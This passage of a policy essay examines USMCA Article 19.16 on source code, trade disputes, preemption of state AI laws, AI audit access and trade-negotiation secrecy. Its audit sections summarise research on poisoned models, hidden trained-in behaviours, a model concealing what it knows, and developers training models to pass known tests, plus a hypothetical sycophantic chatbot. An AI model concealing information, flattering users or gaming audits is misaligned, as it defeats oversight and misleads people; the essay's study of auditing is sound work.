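Cohere's remaining option is to ask the Canadian government for help. Chapter 31 of Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* sets out the procedure for disputes between governments. Canada would first ask Washington, not the state, for consultations. If these failed after 75 days, it could request a panel, normally of five people. The panel would have 150 days from the appointment of its last member to produce a first report and 30 more to finish it. The two governments would then have 45 days to reach a settlement. If everyone met every deadline, the process would take about eleven months.

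Canada would have to show that the state law broke a promise in the pact. Under some chapters, a government may also complain that a measure deprived it of benefits it reasonably expected, even if the measure broke no promise, but this does not apply to the digital trade chapter.

A panel cannot repeal a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcing International Trade Obligations in USMCA* explains that a panel's recommendations do not bind the governments, which may instead agree to change the law or pay compensation. If they reach no agreement, the winning side may suspend benefits "of equivalent effect", for example by raising tariffs. It should first target the sector in dispute, but may target others if that would not be practicable or effective, so Canada could respond to an American software law with a tariff on fruit.

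The requirement of equivalent effect keeps the penalty proportionate to the harm. If the deposit rule cost Canadian companies $20 million a year in sales, Canada could not use it to justify tariffs that cost American exporters billions. The United States could ask the panel to reconvene and rule that the retaliation was "manifestly excessive." Canada's tariffs of September 2026 had nothing to do with source code, and a dispute over code would add little to the existing pressure.

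Governments have used the procedure sparingly. USTR's *Chapter 31 Disputes* lists seven disputes and has final panel reports for four: two on Canadian dairy quotas, one on American solar tariffs and one on the North American content of cars. The United States was the defendant in the solar and car cases. The CUSMA Secretariat's register also marks a case on Mexico's treatment of genetically engineered corn as completed. No panel has yet ruled on the digital trade chapter. The dispute on USTR's list closest to digital regulation, an American complaint about Canada's digital services tax, has no panel report.

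A former USTR official argues in Brookings' *The USMCA dispute settlement mechanism has been successful* that governments comply with rulings when compliance is "politically achievable," not because the text calls the results binding. Washington's long delay in settling the car dispute after losing it fits this view. Cars are among the most important goods the three countries trade, so Washington seems unlikely to move faster to protect a Canadian developer from a state AI law.

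### Whether the threat deters legislators

The critics can accept all of this and still object to Article 19.16. Legislators seldom write laws for American companies alone, so a general rule on source code will also apply to some foreign owner. That gives Canada or Mexico grounds for a complaint, even if legislators weren't thinking of either country. Because Chapter 31 covers "proposed" measures as well as actual ones, either government could complain while a legislature was still debating the bill.

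A dispute over meat labels shows that such pressure can work. In 2015 Congress repealed its country-of-origin labeling rules for beef and pork after Canada and Mexico won a case at the World Trade Organization and gained the right to impose about $1 billion a year in tariffs. No court could have forced the repeal, because Congress had given American law priority over World Trade Organization rules in much the same terms as section 102. Congress acted because the tariffs would have hurt exporters. A dispute over Cohere's code would involve far less trade, but the risk might still deter a state legislator.

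The European Union is a closer parallel. It scaled back its plans for source code in the AI Act partly because of its own trade commitments, and Jones and colleagues' account of that decision is better evidence of deterrence than anything the critics have produced about the United States. Public Citizen's *Making NAFTA Worse*, for example, describes state and federal privacy laws that "could be challenged under the USMCA." It does not name an American bill that opponents defeated or weakened by citing the pact, and neither do the House members or Warren and Schakowsky.

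The USMCA may have led some legislators to drop or weaken proposals without leaving a public record. Consultations between governments are confidential, and a sponsor who drops a clause after a lobbyist mentions a treaty may never explain why. But other legislators have gone ahead. Article 19.16 did not stop the six states that began adopting right-to-repair laws, and the House members report that legislators in twelve more had introduced bills. Public Citizen notes that several states already require audits of the algorithms employers use. In 2024 Congress restricted transfers of Americans' personal data to certain hostile countries, even though the USMCA generally protects cross-border transfers. This is weaker evidence because the law targeted countries outside the pact.

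The record so far mostly supports CCIA's claim that the pact leaves American legislators room to change domestic law. The ownership condition makes the rule a heavier burden on Canada and Mexico, because American companies own so much of the AI software used there. This helps explain why the industry values a rule that burdens it so little at home.

The House members' complaint about Article 19.4 has a similar difficulty. The American laws they want to protect, such as a requirement that platforms share advertising revenue with news outlets, would mainly affect Amazon, Google, Apple and Meta. Canada could hardly argue that Washington was treating Canadian products worse by regulating their largest American competitors. If the members have read the article correctly, it is a much more serious problem for a Canadian parliament that wants to regulate Google than for Congress.

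The critics also argue that a treaty commitment is hard to undo. Deleting Article 19.16 does require the consent of all three governments, and withdrawing from the whole pact to escape one article would make no sense. In July 2026 the New Democrat Coalition (2026), a group of House Democrats, urged Greer to keep and improve the pact, which it said supports 13 million American jobs. But Congress can pass an AI law that conflicts with the article without deleting it or leaving the pact. The law would apply in the United States as soon as it took effect, and the country would then have to settle with Canada and Mexico or accept their retaliation.

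### How Washington tries to override state AI laws

Domestic preemption would take much more power from the states than the pact would. In 2025, the industry supported a ten-year ban on state AI rules. The ban would have covered American developers, and it would have applied without a complaint from a foreign government. The House passed it as part of President Trump's tax bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

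Trump's executive order of December 2025 is weaker because a president cannot repeal a state law by order. When the Justice Department sues a state, it still has to show that the law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. In July 2026 the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). Colorado had already repealed its law.

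The administration has also backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its lawsuit to overturn Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, software that makes nude images of people. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). xAI could not have brought such a case under the USMCA, because it is an American company and section 102 bars private suits.

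Two 2026 drafts in Congress would combine preemption with federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The proposal would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. For three years, states could neither pass nor enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models," as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* puts it. A state might keep its deposit rule by arguing that the rule targets the sale of hiring programs, not the development of models, but developers would certainly contest this.

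The Senate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws.

In the letter published by Representative Jan Schakowsky's office, Schakowsky and Warren warn that preemption would leave the companies unregulated because there is no federal AI law. That warning fairly described the 2025 ban. It fits these drafts less well because both would impose federal duties, although the House draft's duties may be much narrower than the state laws it would suspend. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and the current Congress ends in January.

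| | Whose software or models it shields | Who can use it against a state | What happens to the state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 19.16 | Canadian and Mexican owners' | Canada or Mexico before a panel; only the federal government in court | Stays in force unless a federal suit succeeds or the state changes it |
| Executive order of December 2025 | Any developer's | The Justice Department, which needs other legal grounds | Stays in force unless a court strikes it down |
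| House draft | Any developer's | Probably developers as well as the federal government | States could not enforce it for three years if it targets model development |
| Senate draft | Any developer's | Probably developers as well as the federal government | Federal law would override it |

If a bill like the Senate draft passed, the pact would matter less to the states and more to the federal government. A federal agency with the power to block a release might want to read a model's source code first. Article 19.16 would not prevent this for an American model, but it restricts demanding code from a Canadian company such as Cohere as a condition of sale. To get Cohere's code, the agency would have to open a specific examination, rely on the security exception, or enforce the statute anyway and let the government deal with Canada's complaint.

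## Whether overseeing AI requires code or weights

How much an agency would lose without Cohere's source code depends on what it wants to find out. Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky write, in a letter published by Schakowsky's office, that special secrecy for AI source code makes it "virtually impossible" for regulators at home and abroad to hold Big Tech accountable. Their House allies had made a similar claim in November 2025, calling source code and algorithms "necessary" for AI audits, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Goodlander Urge USTR to Revise USMCA Provisions* (2025). Both groups treat code as the main thing an auditor needs, but an auditor can often learn more about an AI system in other ways.

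### What an auditor learns from each kind of access

The developer of the hiring program that penalizes applicants for time out of work could keep the three weights in a separate file, as developers of large models generally do.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | That the program considers time out of work, and which tests the developer reports | The size of the penalty, and whether the documents are accurate |
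| Queries to the running program | That a gap lowers an applicant's chances, and by how much | The reason for the penalty, and any rule that the test applicants do not trigger |
| Internal records and staff | The managers' old decisions, the developer's own test results, and who knew about the penalty | Anything nobody recorded or will admit |
| Source code | Rules that somebody wrote by hand, and how the programmers trained the program | The penalty, which is in the other file |
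| Weights, with the code to run them | The exact penalty, and how the program behaves if the auditor alters it | The reason for the penalty and, in a large model, what most of the weights mean |

For a program this simple, queries can reveal nearly everything. If it reports scores, the auditor can submit an invented applicant with four years of experience and a test mark of 8, who scores 4.4, and then resubmit the same applicant with one month out of work. The score falls to 4.0, so the penalty is 0.4 a month. Two more queries, one with an extra year of experience and one with a higher test mark, reveal the other weights, and the auditor has in effect copied the model. If the program reports only its decisions, the auditor can still find that this applicant gets an interview after three months out of work but not after four.

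Even with all three weights, the auditor would not know whom the penalty hurts, because the program does not collect an applicant's sex. To find out whether it rejects more mothers than fathers, the auditor needs records of real applicants, which are in neither the code nor the weights. The developer's files might also show that an employee had noticed the problem and nobody fixed it. In a discrimination case, such records would probably be more useful than the program.

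Source code is most useful for finding a rule that somebody wrote by hand. Suppose a programmer had added a line rejecting anyone from one postal code with a test mark of exactly 7. With roughly 40,000 US postal codes and eleven possible marks, an auditor without the code might need 440,000 queries to be sure of triggering the rule. A computer could run that many, but if the program read whole CVs, there would be far too many possible CVs to try. Someone reading the code might find the line in an afternoon. Volkswagen's emissions cheat was a deliberate rule of this kind.

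*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors more than "black-box" access, which only lets them query a model. At the time, as far as the public knew, companies gave outside auditors of the leading models little besides black-box access and some documents. With "white-box" access, an auditor can also use the weights, watch the model's internal activity while it answers, and retrain it.

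They object to black-box audits mainly because a limited number of queries can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none. A developer who knows the test questions can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a question would do most to produce a bad answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few new examples to test whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove is still there.

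Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals whatever each wants to hear. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect examples and look for a pattern. Access to the chatbot's internal activity would also let the auditor check whether that activity differs depending on the politics the user has mentioned. Casper and colleagues argue that finding no difference there is stronger evidence that the chatbot will treat both groups alike.

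"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" puts source code in a different category from weights, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The benefit it describes for code is modest, since code mainly saves auditors from rebuilding tools that the developer may have spent weeks or months configuring. The paper is therefore a better argument against CCIA's proposed clause on weights than against Article 19.16, which probably does not protect weights.

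### Audits with and without a view inside

Researchers have since tested whether access to a model's internals helps auditors, with mixed results. In these tests, researchers usually train a secret or a fault into a model and check whether an auditor can find it.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had the information that its user was female but refused to disclose it when asked. During these refusals, tools that read the model's internal activity picked up strong signals for "female." A hiring model could likewise infer an applicant's sex from a CV but generate answers that deny it. Such a signal would show that the model has the information, but not that the information affects who gets an interview.

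*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) comes closer to answering that second question. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some concept. The auditor shifts the activity in that direction and checks whether the model's decisions change. With a hiring model, this would be like making an applicant seem more female without editing the CV. The method often revealed substantial bias where ordinary question-and-answer tests had shown little. The researchers then confirmed the bias with a different query test, so auditors without internal access could apparently have found at least some of it with better queries.

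*AuditBench* (2026) is less favorable to white-box access. An AI investigator tried to identify behavior that researchers had hidden in other models. It could chat with each model and use one additional tool at a time. Black-box tools were the most successful. White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for models that had learned the behavior from invented documents. For models that had learned it from sample conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 percent.

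How the researchers trained the models made a bigger difference. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. An audit that finds nothing is therefore not very reassuring, whether or not the auditor has the weights.

*Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026) tests whether an auditor can identify the task on which a model has been "poisoned", meaning that someone slipped bad examples into its training data to make it misbehave on that task. The researchers compared five ways of ranking 141 candidate tasks on 108 poisoned models. Their black-box method found more of the poisoned tasks than the two white-box methods that also compared each model with its version from before the poisoning. Two other white-box methods ranked every poisoned task in the top three, but only when the auditor also had similar models known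 to be clean, which a real auditor may not have. The paper concludes that access to internal activity did not improve the audit.

But that "black-box" auditor had more access than the public usually gets. It could see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which Casper and colleagues would call "grey-box" access, and it had the earlier version for comparison. The study is good evidence that auditors can sometimes do without weights, but not that they can do without the developer's cooperation.

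A November experiment, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), is the closest to the hiring program, because its models turn a patient's data into a single score. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could send invented patients to a model and receive scores, but it had no access to the weights, the files or the internet. The researchers planted faults where the auditor could not see them, and recorded every query in case it tried to look inside. They provided weights only for two networks without planted faults, so the comparison can show whether weights help an auditor avoid false alarms, but not whether they help it find a fault.

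All these researchers compared queries with access to a model's internals, so their results are of little help in judging the value of source code. They also worked mostly with faults they had created themselves, and accidental faults may be harder to recognize. White-box tools may also improve. For now, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) seems to have the right starting point. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries test the actual system and work no matter how the developer built it. It leaves open when an auditor should get more access.

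"Virtually impossible" is therefore too strong. An agency could detect the hiring program's penalty without seeing its code if the agency could make the developer allow tests. Article 19.16 would prevent this only if a panel accepted Irion's broad reading, which extends the ban to the interfaces auditors use. The lawmakers' claim is stronger for deliberately hidden rules and for dangerous faults so rare that queries are unlikely to trigger them.

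### What current laws ask for

American states have mostly asked for documents. Of their recent AI laws, only Colorado's would cover the hiring program. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier AI act, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

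Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the developer of a program that scores job applicants must tell employers what it is for, what kinds of data went into training it and what its known limitations are. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the program. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the program played. The applicant can then correct wrong information and, where this is "commercially reasonable," ask for a person to reconsider. That person must be able to learn the main factors behind the score, but the law does not require disclosure of "proprietary source code, model weights, or other trade secrets."

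A parent rejected for a six-month gap might learn from this process that the gap counted against them. But the law does not require anyone to compare thousands of applicants to see whether the program rejects parents more often than others. The earlier act came closer because it required impact assessments, which the new one drops, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The earlier act also let the attorney general require a developer's documentation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*. Colorado could restore both duties without asking for any code.

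California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models, and the hiring program is far too small to be covered. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for identifying and managing catastrophic risks, though they may black out trade secrets, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must also report to the state on risks from models they use internally, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill takes "a very light-touch approach."

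New York's RAISE Act is similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* applies to models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion calculations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but do not have to show the weights to anyone.

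An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act went further. As it stood in December 2025, the act required an annual independent audit and gave state officials unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The auditors would have examined the developer's safety protocols, and they would not necessarily have needed source code either. The final version has no such audit. The governor and legislators negotiated changes that replaced much of the text with language like California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

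The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more access. For systems it classes as high-risk, including hiring software, the European Commission's *Article 74* gives authorities the documentation and the training and testing data. They may see source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other tests haven't settled the question. Checking data before code suits the hiring program, since its penalty came from the managers' old decisions. Officials may have to wait to use these powers, because EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay the act's implementation.

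The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or when a developer's documents are not enough. It may ask for access through an interface or by other means, "including source code." This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

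The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, which Article 92 does not mention. They can also ask for the computers that run the model and any access the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer stop recording what the officials do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare for them. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, two days before Warren and Schakowsky sent their letter.

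None of the three state laws conflicts with Article 19.16, even for a Canadian developer. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement as a condition for deploying a model there, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not code. The laws don't demand code from American developers either, even though the article doesn't protect them, so the USMCA is unlikely to be the main reason these laws are so mild.

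If Canada copied the European rules, it could probably rely on Article 19.16's exception for specific inspections and examinations, because European officials must give reasons and name the system they want to see. Copying the power to demand weights would be riskier if the three governments adopted CCIA's clause. The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if it urgently needs to prevent serious harm and the developer appears to have broken the rules. If Canada used a similar power to block a model whose developer had refused to provide its weights, the developer could argue that disclosure had become a condition for marketing the model.

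### Letting inspectors in without letting the weights out

The best reason to limit access is that someone might steal the weights and remove the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite research in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. The public therefore has its own interest in keeping a dangerous model's weights secret.

Source code is less dangerous to reveal, but companies also argue that it is not very useful. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than reading its code, such as testing its answers. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was probably right about behavior a model has learned, since the code does not contain it. But "always" goes too far, because programmers write some rules into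 the code by hand.

Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to let auditors study a model without taking a copy away. A developer can run the auditors' programs on its own computers and send back only the results. Auditors can first try their tests on a mock version of the model. For work that needs full access, they can use a secure room at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would cover what the auditors remember after they leave.

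Even with these precautions, some results contain enough information for an auditor to reconstruct part of the model, so somebody has to decide which requests are safe. Casper and colleagues admit that designing a remote system that is both secure and flexible enough is an unsolved problem. They also argue that auditors may be less of a risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. That is plausible for know-how, but each additional person with access to the weights could leak them.

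The European rules use some of the same safeguards. Before the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must check the expert's security arrangements and any contracts the expert has had with the developer or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can raise concerns about the choice, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

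A secure room would not let a government avoid Article 19.16, but it might help with CCIA's clause, which mentions only "disclosure" of weights. If an auditor's program runs on the developer's computers and returns only test results, the developer has arguably not disclosed the weights.

Some developers may accept supervised inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside AI laboratories and require risk assessments and outside testing. This is one developer's view, and a large company can afford to host evaluators more easily than a small one. But Amodei apparently thinks Anthropic can protect its valuable weights even with evaluators in the building.

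Governments would also have to pay for people who can do the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, according to Casper and colleagues. Colorado gave its attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law's first fiscal year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee.

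## How much public scrutiny trade talks receive

Much of Warren and Schakowsky's worry is that trade negotiators could privately rule out inspections of a model's weights that a legislature would have to argue for in public. In the review of the North American pact, the technology associations' written requests are public, but it is much harder to find out what the negotiators have done about them.

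### From public notice to final text

The 2020 law that put the pact into effect sets most of the American procedure for a joint review. This is how open each stage of the first review has been:

| Stage | What the public can see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, September 2025 | The full notice | Nothing |
| Written comments, to early November | The comments | Companies' meetings with USTR |
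| Hearing, 3 to 5 December | The testimony and a full transcript | Nothing |
| Report to Congress, 16 and 17 December | Greer's opening statement | Lawmakers' questions, his answers and the advisory committees' reports |
| Negotiation, since March 2026 | Joint statements, lists of topics and what officials tell reporters | Draft text, except for cleared advisers and some members of Congress |
| Amendment or side agreement, if any | The final text once the governments publish it, and any bill in Congress | The drafts |

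USTR (2025) published a notice asking for views on how the pact was operating. It allowed 45 days for comments instead of the usual 30 and received 1,514, according to Greer's *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees* (2025). Nearly 150 witnesses then testified on 30 panels, including two panels on digital issues. At the hearing, CCIA recommended its AI annex, and Rethink Trade and Public Citizen criticized the digital trade chapter. USTR published the transcript six days after the hearing ended.

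Critics have used these records. Warren and Schakowsky's claim about model weights traces back, through Public Citizen, to CCIA's public comments. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025) cites ITIF's comments in a footnote to her accusation that groups funded by Big Tech were trying to preempt regulation through trade deals. Anyone can read these filings, so a company that submitted its request to USTR this way was probably not trying to hide it.

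But written comments show only what companies are willing to ask for in public. In the same letter, Warren and two other senators complained of an "undisclosed number" of private meetings between USTR and corporate lobbyists. The senators did not say what anyone had asked for at these meetings, and they had no way to know without records from USTR or the lobbyists.

### The dispute over USTR's report

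Before a six-year review, USTR must "report" to Congress's two trade committees, House Ways and Means and Senate Finance. In early December 2025, the trade press reported that Greer planned to do so orally in a closed briefing. On 16 December, Warren, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Tina Smith of Minnesota wrote to him asking for a complete written report, open to public comment, by the legal deadline of 2 January.

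The senators doubted that a ninety-minute briefing could deal with so many comments, and they worried about the precedent for later reviews. They pointed out that in 2017 the first Trump administration had published its objectives for renegotiating NAFTA. They asked Greer to tell them by 30 December which outside groups had helped decide his objectives.

Greer briefed the House committee on the day the senators wrote, and the Senate committee the next day. He acknowledged that some lawmakers had expected a written report but said the statute did not require one. Instead he published his 13-page opening statement, which summarizes the comments and the hearing, assesses the pact and lists what the administration wanted from each country. He told the committees that the advisory committees' reports were confidential, but offered summaries to members and their cleared staff. USTR does not appear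 to have published a fuller report since.

Greer was right that the U.S. Code's *Participation in joint reviews with Canada and Mexico* does not specify a written report. The senators could reply that the law requires USTR to "report" before a six-year review but only to "brief" the committees after one, so Congress probably meant different things by the two words. The 2017 precedent supports their case less, because those talks were held under trade promotion authority, which came with its own duties to notify and consult Congress.

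They could also have made more of the law's requirement that USTR give its "precise recommendation for action." Greer gave a "non-exhaustive" list of issues, some as general as strengthening the rules on where goods come from. Source code and AI were not on it, but because the list was open-ended, nobody outside the talks could tell whether he would raise them later.

Outside assessments differ. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) calls the first review "a procedural success" and says USTR submitted the reports that Congress required. The Congressional Research Service leaves open whether the administration met its duty to consult. It suggests that Congress could amend the law to say whether reports must be oral, written or both, which would be a simple way to prevent the same argument next time.

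### Who sees the draft text

At the December hearing, Melinda St. Louis, who directs Public Citizen's trade program, asked the three governments to publish their proposals and negotiating texts (*Testimony of Melinda St. Louis*, 2025).

Congress set up a system of trade advisory committees in 1974, and members from outside government can read classified American negotiating texts if they have security clearance. Greer's statement mentions 15 committees for industry, seven for agriculture and one for labor. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2026) lists others, including one on the environment and an intergovernmental committee for state and local officials.

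Warren and Representative Pramila Jayapal objected to this system in an August 2023 letter to the Biden administration. Critics like them argue that it favors business and lets companies influence texts that the public cannot see. Business groups reply that negotiators need people who know how an industry works.

Both arguments apply to a clause on model weights. Negotiators would need someone to explain how developers store weights and who can copy them, and the developers know this best. But those companies would benefit from the clause and would have little reason to point out that it lacked an exception for regulators. A state attorney general would probably notice the omission at once. No public evidence shows that the government has drafted such a clause, or that any adviser has seen one in this review.

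Congress gained a stronger right to see drafts when the United States declined to extend the pact. Before each yearly review meeting, the two trade committees can now ask for any text that USTR plans to submit to Canada and Mexico at the meeting. USTR might argue that this does not cover text it gives Mexico in separate rounds of talks, where most of the bargaining has taken place so far. The law also requires USTR to keep the committees informed of developments related to the review, but that does not clearly entitle them to drafts.

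Complaints about secrecy come from both parties. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Republican senator Katie Britt introduced a resolution accusing USTR of negotiating a new joint interpretation of the pact's investment rules without letting members of Congress see the text, according to congress.wiki (2025).

Negotiators often defend confidentiality by saying it helps them bargain. Suppose Greer asked Canada for a clause on weights but would drop it for better access to the Canadian dairy market. If Canadian officials knew the clause mattered little to him, they would offer less to be rid of it. This is a good reason to hide what a negotiator would settle for, but a weaker one to hide a proposal that Canada has already received, because then only the public hasn't read it. Publication could still make a compromise harder, since whoever wanted the clause would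 see Greer drop it. Legislators face the same difficulty when they bargain over a published bill.

In 2023, Congress required limited disclosure of any further deals under a trade initiative between the United States and Taiwan. The law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025), requires USTR to show American drafts to the congressional committees before giving them to Taiwan. The agreement must also be on a public website for at least 60 days before the president enters into it. President Biden signed the law but said he would disregard some of its rules on drafts if they interfered with his power to negotiate.

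A similar law for the North American pact would leave the drafts confidential, but the public would have two months to read a clause on AI model weights and object before it bound the United States.

### When Congress has to vote

In June 2026, Prime Minister Carney said American officials did not want to change the pact's "fundamental architecture" because changing it would trigger a vote in Congress (Platt, 2026, *US Wants to Avoid Congressional Vote on Trade Deal, Carney Says*). The Miami Herald reported that Greer promised to seek Congress's approval if a revised pact changed American law, but did not expect to need such changes. A Republican lawmaker could also imagine a way to avoid a vote, but Democrats, including Linda Sánchez of California, wanted one.

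Trade promotion authority, which guaranteed trade deals a vote in Congress without amendments, lapsed in 2021. This gives the administration another reason to avoid Congress. If a revised pact required a new American law, that law would have to pass as an ordinary bill. Members could try to add conditions on many subjects, including cars and chatbots, and a minority of senators could block the bill.

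Congress and the executive branch disagree about whether Congress would have to approve the revision if it required no new law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Finance Committee wrote in 2020 that even updating an existing trade agreement requires Congress's assent. Several administrations have taken a broader view of their powers. The Obama administration argued that it could join an agreement against counterfeiting without a vote because American law already met the requirements. The Biden administration relied on the statute that makes USTR the country's lead trade negotiator. Courts have said little about the question and may leave it to Congress and the executive branch.

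A promise not to demand model weights would probably fall into this disputed area. No general law requires developers to hand over their weights before release, so Congress would have nothing to repeal, and the administration could accept CCIA's clause and claim that no vote was necessary. The critics' fear is well founded here, because promises not to start doing something are the easiest to make without Congress. The same reasoning would let Greer delete Article 19.16, as Warren and Schakowsky want, without a vote if Canada and Mexico agreed.

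The governments could also leave the chapter unchanged and sign a side letter or issue a joint interpretation. ICPA considers both possible for AI. Either could change how the pact treats weights while attracting less attention than a formal amendment.

Congress should eventually see such a deal, because the secretary of state must send it the text of international agreements, and of some nonbinding ones, along with the legal authority for each (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress extended the requirement to those nonbinding agreements in 2022. More disclosure was needed, since one earlier study had counted 1,225 trade agreements without specific congressional approval and found that some were not publicly available. But the requirement does not ensure that lawmakers see a text while they can still change it.

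### How a bill or an agency rule compares

Article 19.16 was adopted more publicly than a side letter would be. Congress had more than a year to study the signed text before approving it in January 2020, long enough for House Democrats to win changes elsewhere in the pact. Some lawmakers also objected to the article that protects online platforms from liability for what users post, but it stayed in. The Congressional Research Service's account of these debates describes no comparable fight over Article 19.16's source code rule, and most members seem to have cared more about other parts of the pact.

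Under trade promotion authority, senators also could not vote on Article 19.16 by itself. A senator who disliked it could only vote against the whole pact, including its rules on cars and crops. When a ten-year ban on state AI rules appeared in an ordinary bill, the 2025 tax bill, opponents could read it and campaign against it alone, and the Senate removed it.

Lobbyists also help draft ordinary bills in private, and party leaders sometimes release hundreds of pages shortly before a vote. The ban on state rules was a small part of a very large bill. Trade deals differ from bills more in what legislators can do after reading the first draft than in who influences it.

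Trade talks differ even more from agency rulemaking. A federal agency that wanted to adopt a binding rule never to demand a model's weights before release would normally have to publish the proposal, take comments and respond to the important ones. Anyone the rule harmed might then be able to challenge it in court. The Administrative Procedure Act sets these requirements but exempts foreign affairs.

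In the review of the pact, the public had to comment before there was any official wording. An opponent of CCIA's request had to find one line in 1,514 submissions and guess whether USTR would take it up. If negotiators write a clause on model weights, they do not have to ask for comments again.

### The 2027 review

Comments and requests to testify for the next review are due by 12 January 2027, but USTR has not yet set a hearing date, according to Neuffer (2026) in *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*. Commenters may suggest specific actions for USTR to propose, such as adding an exception for regulators to CCIA's clause, and can respond to one another in writing for a week after the hearing.

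The three governments have not announced when they will meet. At least 70 days beforehand, USTR must report to the two trade committees on what progress it has made and what it intends to propose. If the governments met on 1 July, the report would be due by 22 April. The law again uses the word "report," so Greer could again deliver it orally.

By then he will face Democratic committee chairs, because Democrats take control of both houses in January. The trade committees can call him to testify and ask for any text he plans to submit at the meeting. Committees can also subpoena USTR's records of its meetings with lobbyists, which Warren and Schakowsky could not do with a letter. The administration might refuse, and the committees would then have to go to court for the records. Congress could put conditions on USTR's funding, which came to $88 million for the 2026 fiscal year, but that would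 require Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

Any new law on trade powers would have to get past the president's veto. The *Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act of 2026* (Wyden, 2026) would make clear that binding trade agreements need congressional approval and would give the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative an inspector general. It would also take away much of the president's power over tariffs, so Trump would almost certainly veto it.

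The trade law blog post *Could Congress Extend the USMCA for Another Term?* (2026) asks whether a Democratic Congress could itself try to extend the pact. It raises the idea "just for fun" and says the administration would probably resist. An extension would keep Article 19.16 in force beyond 2036 unless the three governments changed the text.

Democrats do not agree on that article. Wyden wants Congress to have more control over trade deals, but he also criticized the Biden administration for giving up digital trade rules in 2023. The new majorities may agree more easily that they should see a clause on weights before Greer signs it than on whether he should sign it.

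## What recent American trade deals say about digital rules

The Trump administration has been signing new trade deals without a congressional vote, while Congress and the executive branch argue over who must approve them. As of August 2026, USTR's *Presidential Tariff Actions* listed ten signed agreements on "reciprocal trade," mostly with smaller economies, along with looser frameworks for partners such as the European Union and Japan. In a typical deal, the other country changes some of its rules and the United States lowers tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025. If governments are turning contested regulation into trade concessions, the evidence should be in these deals.

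### What the partners promised

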